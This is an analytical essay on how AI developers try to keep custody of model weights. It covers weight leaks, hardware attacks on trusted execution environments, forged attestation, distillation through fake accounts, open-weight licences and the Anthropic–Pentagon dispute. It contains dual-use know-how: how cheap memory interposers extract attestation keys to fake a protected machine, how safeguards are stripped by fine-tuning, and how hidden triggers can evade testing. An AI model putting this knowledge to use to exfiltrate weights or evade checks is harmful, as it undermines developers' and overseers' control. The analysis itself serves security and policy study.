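Meta lost control of its LLaMA language models in 2023 after offering readable weights to selected outsiders. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, Meta made the models available on 24 February to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who requested access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the entire package on the forum 4chan.

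The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta could not stop the sharing by contacting one website. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and models, and Meta sent takedown requests. In one notice, quoted by Vice, Meta called a GitHub copy a copyright infringement. That copy was offline when Vice published. Takedowns make a leaked model harder to find, but they don't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

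Two US senators complained in a letter to Meta that the company's vetting seemed to have been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Stricter vetting would have reduced the number of recipients who might leak the models, but every approved recipient would still have had a complete working copy. The licence also did not bind people who downloaded LLaMA from 4chan, because they had not accepted it.

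In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a compressed 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old Mistral model and the copy was watermarked. A watermark can help a developer identify the customer, but Mistral could not recover the file.

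### Theft by an insider or an intruder

Employees can also take files their company never meant to share. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI data centres to a personal account. They alleged that he pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The documents he took were much smaller than a large model's weights.

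The size of the weights gives some protection against an intruder copying them over a network. Two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the hospital's firewall limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the transfer would take six months, and somebody would probably notice it. A decryption key is short enough to send almost instantly over either connection.

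An intruder with the key would still need the encrypted weights. The hospital may guard those less carefully because they look useless, and a backup contractor might have a copy too. The developer should require the hospital to protect the encrypted file as well as the key.

Threatening to withdraw access does not directly affect a thief who was never a customer. It can still give the hospital a reason to invest in security if the developer penalises careless storage as well as deliberate leaks.

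### Opening the protected hardware

When the developer supplies only encrypted weights, the hospital's processors must keep the hospital from reading them. In 2025, academic teams published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat this protection on widely used server processors. Each requires physical access to the machine. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the attacker inserts a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot.

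The equipment is cheap. The Battering RAM interposer costs $50 according to The Hacker News (2025), and less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, puts the equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they built their device for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They say computer hobbyists could do the same with second-hand parts.

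The table also draws on Intel's accounts. SGX is Intel's technology for protecting individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 | Ability to read and change protected memory |
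| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon processors with DDR4 | Secrets from protected memory, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | SGX and TDX on newer Xeon processors, and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 processors, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

TEE.fail matters most to the hospital because NVIDIA's reference design relies on protected virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine that had passed every check as fully up to date. They could then use the key to sign reports for software that ran without protection.

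The hospital could use the attestation key from one of its eight listed servers to forge a report that satisfied the key-release policy's rules about its processor and software. Checking the graphics chip might not prevent this either. Chuang and colleagues passed that check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while running work outside any protected environment. If the broker sent the decryption key to such a machine, the hospital could copy the decrypted weights.

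Better protection for attestation keys would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all keep the same master key in protected memory. They took a private key directly from one machine's protected program and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A developer that encrypts every deployer's copy with one key takes a similar risk. Separate keys would prevent one stolen key from unlocking every copy, but anyone who decrypted a single copy would still have essentially the same model that every deployer has.

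#### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it did not plan to list them in the standard public catalogue of security flaws. It added that an integrity-checking mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail, which works differently, affects both processor families. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

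The manufacturers had excluded physical attacks from their guarantees before these results appeared, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" that decision. The exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and wants protection from other tenants or a dishonest remote administrator. But it leaves a model developer exposed, because the attacker the developer most needs to stop is the hospital that the licence restricts, which owns the server, keeps it in its basement and employs the people who maintain it.

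A complete fix would probably require new processors. On these servers, the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, which Sakurai identifies as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, an earlier version of SGX avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte for the server version. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors through an update.

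#### Proving who has the machine

Most later fixes try to establish who physically controls a server. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. AMD has a comparable arrangement for cloud companies. Sakurai's own system lets any organisation certify its machines, works with processors from any of the main manufacturers, and adds about five milliseconds to a check. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of machines and their locations. A new entry needs a majority vote and evidence that is hard to produce, such as having a member witness the machine in person.

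These systems would help against an outsider who buys a second-hand server, extracts its attestation key and poses as the hospital, but not against the hospital itself, because the certificate would correctly show that server 3 belongs to the hospital. Sakurai also explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the certifying organisation's machines.

The developer could require an independent company to keep the servers in a guarded building. Ownership and location checks would then be useful, but the hospital would no longer have the model on its own premises. If the servers have to stay in the hospital's basement, the developer can still use tamper-evident seals, but an inspector who finds a broken seal cannot retrieve the weights.

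### Stolen keys

An administrator may be able to steal an attestation secret without opening the server. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) did this using software alone on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attack needs full control of the host machine's software and the ability to change its firmware. A hospital's own administrators would normally have both.

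AMD gives each processor a secret root seed and uses it to calculate a different attestation key for each firmware version. The calculation works in only one direction, so someone who takes over old firmware should be unable to obtain the keys for newer versions. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed itself, which let them forge valid reports for any version. Requiring the latest firmware does not stop this attack, because the attacker can forge a report showing that version.

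AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. But that flaw is in code built permanently into the processor, so a hospital with a Milan server could still exploit it. A cautious developer would refuse to release keys to any Milan machine. Vendors usually fix security flaws with updates. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how Intel issues new components and customers install them, after which attestation can again show that a machine is in a trustworthy state. This works only if the attacker cannot forge evidence of having installed the update.

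The developer's own signing key can also be stolen. Suppose that on 1 March someone steals the key that signs monthly licences, and the developer finds out on 20 March. For nineteen days, the thief can issue licences that every server accepts. Servers with a network connection can learn to reject them on 20 March, but servers in an air-gapped ministry may keep accepting them until someone delivers an update in June. The developer can recover from this because a forged licence lets a server keep running but doesn't reveal the weights.

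The loss becomes permanent if the same key also approves software. The thief could then approve a serving program that writes the decrypted weights to disk, and replacing the key afterwards would not delete that copy.

| What escapes | What the new holder can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | Run, alter and copy that version indefinitely | Take legal action, trace the source and withhold later versions |
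| Decryption key | Read every encrypted file that the key opens | Use a new key for later files; files already delivered stay exposed |
| Developer's signing key | Forge whatever the key approves, such as licences | Make devices stop trusting the key |
| A chip's attestation key | Make an unprotected machine appear protected | Refuse to release keys to that chip, once it knows of the theft |
| A large collection of answers | Train an imitation of some of the model's abilities | Close the account and restrict further answers |

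### Copying ability through answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, requires neither the weights nor a key. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission through the false accounts described earlier. Anthropic's figures vary widely between the three laboratories.

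| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the laboratory sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

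Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed response and to grade answers against a marking scheme. The written reasoning would give a new model worked steps to learn from. A laboratory can use the grades to reward its own model for better work, so it benefits from Claude's judgement even if it copies none of Claude's text.

The 16 million exchanges were spread across about 24,000 accounts, which is fewer than 700 each. A doctor who requested three summaries every working day would make about as many requests in a year, so a limit on each account would have to be very strict to stop a campaign spread this widely. A limit on a large customer might not stop a campaign either. The hospital could request 100,000 summaries a month without exceeding its licence, and at that rate it would pass DeepSeek's total in about six weeks.

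If the hospital only wants clinical summaries, a new model trained on the original's summaries of patient records might be good enough to replace it. That would raise r, the value the hospital keeps after losing access. Those summaries would teach the new model little about programming or law, so a general-purpose rival would need a far larger and more varied collection of outputs.

Anthropic warns that an imitation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A laboratory that collects only useful answers gives its new model few refusals to learn from, even if the original model was trained to refuse dangerous requests. Closing the laboratory's accounts stops it from collecting more answers, but it can keep training on those it already has. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but does not claim to have stopped the release.

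Anthropic has an interest in the accusation, because the three laboratories compete with it and it uses the episode to argue for restricting chip exports to China. It can count the exchanges from its own records, but its statement gives no measure of how much they improved the rival models. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the accusation in a long dispute over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Using false accounts to evade a ban is easier to condemn than distillation itself.

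A developer can make distillation less efficient by withholding the model's internal scores, but it still has to give paying customers useful answers. Das also warns that restricted information can leak through other routes, such as diagnostic tools and telemetry, so limiting only the main service may not be enough.

### The risk from many deployers

Even if each deployer is unlikely to leak, a developer that supplies many of them faces a substantial combined risk. Suppose each of n deployers has an independent probability p of leaking the weights in any year. The probability of at least one leak within t years is:

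1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each of 50 deployers independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting a copy escape, the chance that at least one copy escapes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, in one year and 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent, in three.

| Deployers | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
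| 200 | 87% | 99.8% |

The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and a careful hospital with encrypted weights may be much less likely to leak them. The yearly risk of a leak across 50 deployers would stay at 5 per cent only if each had about a one in a thousand chance of leaking.

Security also varies between deployers. If 49 of the 50 meet that standard and the last has a 20 per cent chance of leaking, the combined risk is about 24 per cent, most of it from one site. The developer would reduce the risk more by dropping that customer or improving its security than by tightening security at the other 49.

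The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but deployers often buy the same hardware, and sites with a shared weakness tend to leak in the same years. For a given average risk, this makes a year with no leaks more likely. However, publishing a cheap attack can raise the risk everywhere at once. If it raised each site's yearly chance of a leak from 1 to 3 per cent, the chance of at least one leak among 50 deployers would reach 78 per cent that year.

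Hosting avoids much of this because adding a customer does not add another place where someone could copy the weights, but each new customer can still collect the model's answers for distillation.

### What the developer keeps after a leak

The developer still has legal claims. If the hospital leaked the weights, the developer can sue for breach of contract and keep any deposit. Against strangers it has to rely on more general law, as Meta did with copyright. A stranger might reply that copyright doesn't cover the weights because training software, not a human author, chose the numbers in the file. Legal action works best against companies that can be found and have something to lose. A large business is unlikely to build a product on a model that it would have to hide from its customers and auditors.

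Fingerprints can help the developer find out whose copy escaped and prevent a second leak, for example by suspending deliveries to a careless customer.

Anyone who wants to use the leaked file also needs suitable machines. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 25 of them just to hold two terabytes of weights. The largest version of LLaMA has 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fit on two H100s. Compression can reduce these requirements, often with some loss of quality. Most individuals therefore cannot run the largest leaked models at full quality, but a government or a large company could.

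The developer can also refuse support. A hospital that runs a leaked copy gets no corrections when researchers find a dangerous error, and no help connecting the model to a new record system. It would also have to explain to its regulator why it was using the model without a licence.

#### How quickly newer versions restore the developer's advantage

A leaked file doesn't improve, so someone cut off from the developer's new releases falls further behind each month. Eventually, openly available models overtake the leaked one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones, though the gap may have changed since then.

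If models improve steadily and the developer's newest version leaks, then after t months the leaked copy is t months behind the developer's latest model. If the best open model is always L months behind, the holder of the leaked copy can switch to it once t exceeds L. Losing access to new releases therefore sets the holder back by t or L months of progress, whichever is smaller.

| Months since the leak | Open models 6 months behind | Open models 12 months behind | No open models |
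|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

Immediately after the leak, the threat to withhold new versions has little effect because the holder already has the latest one. The threat becomes stronger as the leaked copy ages, but the developer's lead over open models limits how strong it can get. If that lead shrinks from 12 months to 6, the most the developer can threaten to withhold also halves.

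The value of newer versions also depends on the task. A company selling a programming assistant may lose customers if its model is six months old. If the leaked model already writes good clinical summaries, the hospital may not care about an improvement in advanced mathematics. A leaked model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after newer models are released, so later releases protect the developer's revenue much better than they protect the public.

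### Open weights under a licence

A developer that publishes its weights under a licence gives up custody from the start. Anyone can download the file, and the licence works only if users obey it or a court enforces it.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for everyone. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone delete the old one.

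Users often remove restrictions from open models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open image generators have also become the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Criminal law already forbids that use, and people willing to break the law are unlikely to obey a licence. These examples show that violations are common, but not what share of users commits them, because nobody can observe most private use.

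Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Meta's open Llama model to build a military intelligence tool. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation. The violation became known because they had described their work in a published paper. Even then, Meta could not cut off their access, because the model ran without a key or account that Meta controlled.

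A licence can still influence an identifiable company that sells a product in a country where the developer can sue. Such a company may avoid a model whose licence forbids its business. In the earlier model of withdrawal as a penalty, however, r roughly equals v for every holder of open weights, because each can keep using the model after a violation. Any deterrent has to come from damages, bad publicity or the loss of something else the developer supplies.

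Before publishing a model, the developer can also limit what it learns by filtering its training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering substantially reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. In one of them, the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Another study found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The method seems to work better for specialised technical knowledge than for general behaviour such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. It would not help enforce a licence that permits clinical summaries but forbids ranking job applicants, because both tasks rely on the same ability to read and compare documents.

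## When the deployer rejects the developer's conditions

A hospital that badly wants a model may accept encrypted weights, a monthly licence or a filter it can't remove, but a customer with more bargaining power can refuse. In 2026 the US Department of War refused much milder conditions: two restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy that had no technical enforcement. The dispute led to two conflicting federal rulings, and the Department has since stopped using Anthropic's Claude models.

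### A restriction without a switch

Anthropic could not read the Department's prompts or their risk scores, and could not alter or shut down a deployed Claude model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed in its order of 27 August 2026, and called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

By January 2026 the policy had fewer restrictions than the one for commercial customers, and it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While both prohibitions were in force, the Department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

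The Department nevertheless came to believe that Anthropic wanted a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March 2026 that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The court found no explanation of how Anthropic could do this, and the government later backed away from the claim.

Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. If an officer had skipped the call, Anthropic would not have known, and Claude would have kept working unless its training led it to refuse the task. But an officer who respects the contract has to wait for Anthropic's answer, even if the software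 would let him proceed. The Department could therefore reasonably object to the terms without believing in a hidden switch, but its objection was not evidence that the software was insecure.

### From the demand to the designations

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

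On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it working with the Department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that invoking the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, whereas the designation treated it as a threat.

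Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

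Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March that the Department had designated it under section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

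The Department could cost Anthropic far more than the value of its own contract, because the designation also threatened Anthropic's sales to companies that wanted military work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Department also had other suppliers. OpenAI agreed to supply it on the day of Trump's order, and Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the Department had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems. In the earlier model of withdrawal as a penalty, these agreements raised r, the value a customer keeps after losing one supplier.

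### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in California and the 2018 Act designation in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the wording of the two laws, which explains much of the difference between the rulings.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
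|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or other manipulation |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the Department retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it responded to the refusal of a contract term |
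| Was Anthropic entitled to respond before the designation? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The California court accepted that the Department could choose its own suppliers. But by then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. The court found that the government had acted mainly to punish Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. It also found that section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

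Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned in the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training restrictions into it. In their view, the definition of risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a passage quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and did not dispute the California court's reading of section 3252. They also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude.

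The two courts do disagree about retaliation. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Department took no action against Anthropic during two years of public advocacy, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. This is good evidence that the refusal triggered the designation, but the refusal is a weaker explanation for the wider ban that Hegseth announced on 27 February, since the Department could have replaced Claude without telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The California court ruled on that wider ban, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the 2018 Act.

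Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive or deceptive manipulation, because in the 2018 Act the phrase ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith, if officials disliked the restriction. She concluded that the Act did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide whether it was also retaliation.

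According to a National Law Review article, the majority's reading could reach ordinary commercial software. A supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying could be said to "deny" the government access, and a supplier that can send updates could be said to "manipulate" its product. If later courts agree, almost any technical means of enforcing conditions could give the government grounds to exclude the developer who uses it. Anthropic had no such means once Claude Gov was deployed, so a developer that kept the decryption key or signed monthly licences would be more exposed to exclusion than Anthropic was.

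Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes its argument that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

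The Department of Defense has "ceased the use of Anthropic products", a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using those products.

### Control through the next version

In the D.C. Circuit, the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a copy of Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Since each update to Claude is a whole new model, Anthropic had no continuing control over the copy it had delivered, but the Department would need Anthropic again whenever it wanted a better one.

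If a developer wants a defence ministry to stop using its model to watch the country's own citizens, the developer can train the next version to refuse recognisable surveillance requests and offer it to the ministry. The ministry can then install that version, keep the old one or buy from a rival. The better its alternatives, the less inconvenience it will accept.

Say the new version would be worth 14 per month to the ministry without the refusals, the old version is worth 10, and a rival's model is worth 11 after the cost of switching. The ministry will install the new version only if the refusals cost it less than 3. More generally, if N, O and R are the values of the new version, the old version and the best rival, the developer can impose restrictions that cost up to:

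N − max(O, R)

As with a leaked copy, this limit is close to zero just after a delivery and rises as the developer improves its model, but it stays low if the developer has a strong rival. The same limit applies if the developer adds no refusals and only threatens to withhold the new version. At least eight other companies were willing to supply the Department's classified systems, so it probably had little to fear from losing future versions of Claude.

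The delivered copy also protects a customer while it changes supplier. If a developer hosts the model and cuts the ministry off without notice, the ministry has no model until it finishes changing supplier, which might take six months. If it has its own copy, it can keep using that until the replacement is ready. The six-month phase-out suggests that the Department depended on Claude for some of its work, but Anthropic could not have switched off the deployed copies to gain concessions.

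#### Whether testing can reveal unwanted changes

The Department could test each new version before approving it, and the California court noted that the government had not explained why these tests would miss hidden biases. The appeal judges were more worried at the hearing in May, where Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

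Any developer's model could have a fault that a large test misses. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 random prompts has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding the problem. A deliberately hidden fault could be even rarer, because its designer could choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. To exclude only Anthropic on these grounds, the Department needed a reason to trust Anthropic less than its competitors, and the two courts disagreed about whether the Department had a legitimate one.

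### When a government compels the developer

Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead of compelling it to supply Claude, but another government might compel a developer. How well the developer can resist depends partly on what it has kept. Releasing a decryption key or signing a licence takes one short act, and officials can easily check the result by starting the model. An order to train a version without refusals is harder to enforce because it requires months of skilled work from people who may object to it. If the resulting model is poor, officials will struggle to tell whether those people were reluctant or the work was technically difficult.

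A developer that controls a customer only through future versions may therefore be harder to compel than one that holds a key. But this is much less true if the government can obtain readable weights, because its own engineers could then remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

Governments can also stop a willing developer from supplying a willing customer. Harris and Cho write that the US Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Suppose a similar 18-day control had blocked renewals for foreign hospitals running a model on 30-day licences. If expiry dates were spread evenly over the month, about 60 per cent of the hospitals would have needed a new licence during those 18 days. A foreign hospital therefore has to consider the policies of the developer's government as well as the developer's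 reliability.

### What deployers ask for

The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or condition access can create an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". A hospital that deploys a model faces the same risk. If the model stops during a busy night in the emergency department, patients wait just as long whether the developer acted from malice, made a billing error or lost its network connection. The developer could also wait until the hospital has rebuilt its records around the model, then demand higher fees or new conditions at the next renewal.

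Developers can reply that without some control over the model, they have to rely on trust and the courts to enforce their conditions. For example, if the Department had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic could not have seen it, and secrecy rules might have kept witnesses quiet. Neither ruling decided whether anyone had broken the two prohibitions, because Anthropic sued over the designations, not breach of contract.

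If a developer sues a defence ministry for breaking a usage condition, courts may also hesitate to intervene while the case is pending, especially in wartime. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the litigation. It said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and was reluctant to manage military procurement during an active conflict.

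A deployer that accepts some conditions can still ask for protection against losing the model.

| Demand | What it protects against | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The developer's bankruptcy or a long outage | Some of the threat of cutting off access, especially if release is quick |
| A second supplier | Any one developer's outage, price rise or refusal | Some of the deployer's dependence |
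| The deployer's own copy of the decryption key | A cut-off | Nearly all technical control, unless sealed software still requires a licence |
| The right to approve updates | Unwanted changes to the model | The power to impose corrections and stricter filters |

#### Escrow

In escrow, a neutral custodian holds something and releases it when agreed events occur. Software buyers use it to secure access to the source code if the supplier goes out of business. A model developer could deposit the decryption key or a stock of signed licences. Licences are safer for the developer because they keep the model running without revealing the weights. Readable weights would be the riskiest deposit because they could also leak from the custodian.

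The custodian can confirm a bankruptcy from public records. Its decision is harder if the developer stops renewing the licence and accuses the hospital of ranking job applicants, and the hospital denies it. If the contract releases the deposit after any interruption longer than a week, a guilty hospital loses only a week of access. A loss that short deters little, as with Apple's quick restoration of certificates. But if the developer can prevent release just by alleging a breach, the hospital has no protection against a false allegation.

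The contract could let the model run while an arbitrator hears the dispute, and require the hospital to put down a deposit that it forfeits if it loses. This protects patients and keeps some of the deterrent. It also lets the forbidden use continue for longer, which may be acceptable for ranking job applicants but not for designing weapons.

An escrow deposit also becomes outdated. The hospital can keep running the version the deposit covers, but the custodian can't produce the next one. Escrow therefore protects much better against a sudden interruption than against a lasting break with the developer.

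#### A second supplier

A hospital can protect itself without the developer's consent by keeping another company's model ready. Suppose its main model is worth 10 a month, a replacement would take six months to arrange, and the hospital estimates a 2 per cent chance each year of a sudden cut-off. A cut-off would lose it 60, so its expected loss is 1.2 a year. Keeping a substitute ready is worthwhile only if it costs less than that, which is 1 per cent of the main model's yearly value. A ministry already quarrelling with its supplier might put the chance at 20 per cent and be willing to pay ten times as much.

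A developer that threatens cut-offs too freely therefore gives more customers a reason to prepare a substitute, which weakens its next threat.

#### Approval of updates

A deployer that fears unwanted changes can ask for sealed software that installs an update only if both the developer and the deployer have signed it. The Department already had a procedural version of this veto, since no new Claude model went into use without its approval. Joint signatures would make the veto harder to bypass, but they would not oblige the developer to offer a new version the deployer likes.

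They also let the deployer refuse an update that corrects a dangerous fault or closes a gap in a filter. The developer could limit this by giving each version an expiry date, so that the hospital could delay a correction for three months, for example, but not indefinitely. A ministry that wanted to approve updates because it feared changed terms would object to the expiry date for the same reason.

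### Sharing control of a key

The developer and the deployer could also divide control of a key so that neither can use it alone. In an m-of-n scheme, n parties each hold a share, and any m of them together can use the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three parties (the developer, the hospital and an independent custodian) should be able to recover it together. The method uses arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, returning to 0 after 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2.

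1. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a random number, say 3.
2. The developer is party 1 and receives 7 + 3 = 10. The hospital is party 2 and receives 7 + 3 + 3 = 13, which becomes 2. The custodian is party 3 and receives 7 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16, which becomes 5.
3. To recover the key, the developer and the hospital compare their shares. Counting from 10 to 2 on this clock takes three steps, so the random number was 3.
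4. They subtract 3 from the developer's 10 and get the key, 7.

The hospital knows only its own share, 2. Every possible key from 0 to 10 fits that share with exactly one choice of random number, so the hospital learns nothing about which key is correct. Real schemes use far larger numbers. To require three shares rather than two, the person setting up the scheme adds a second random number and uses a curve instead of a straight line.

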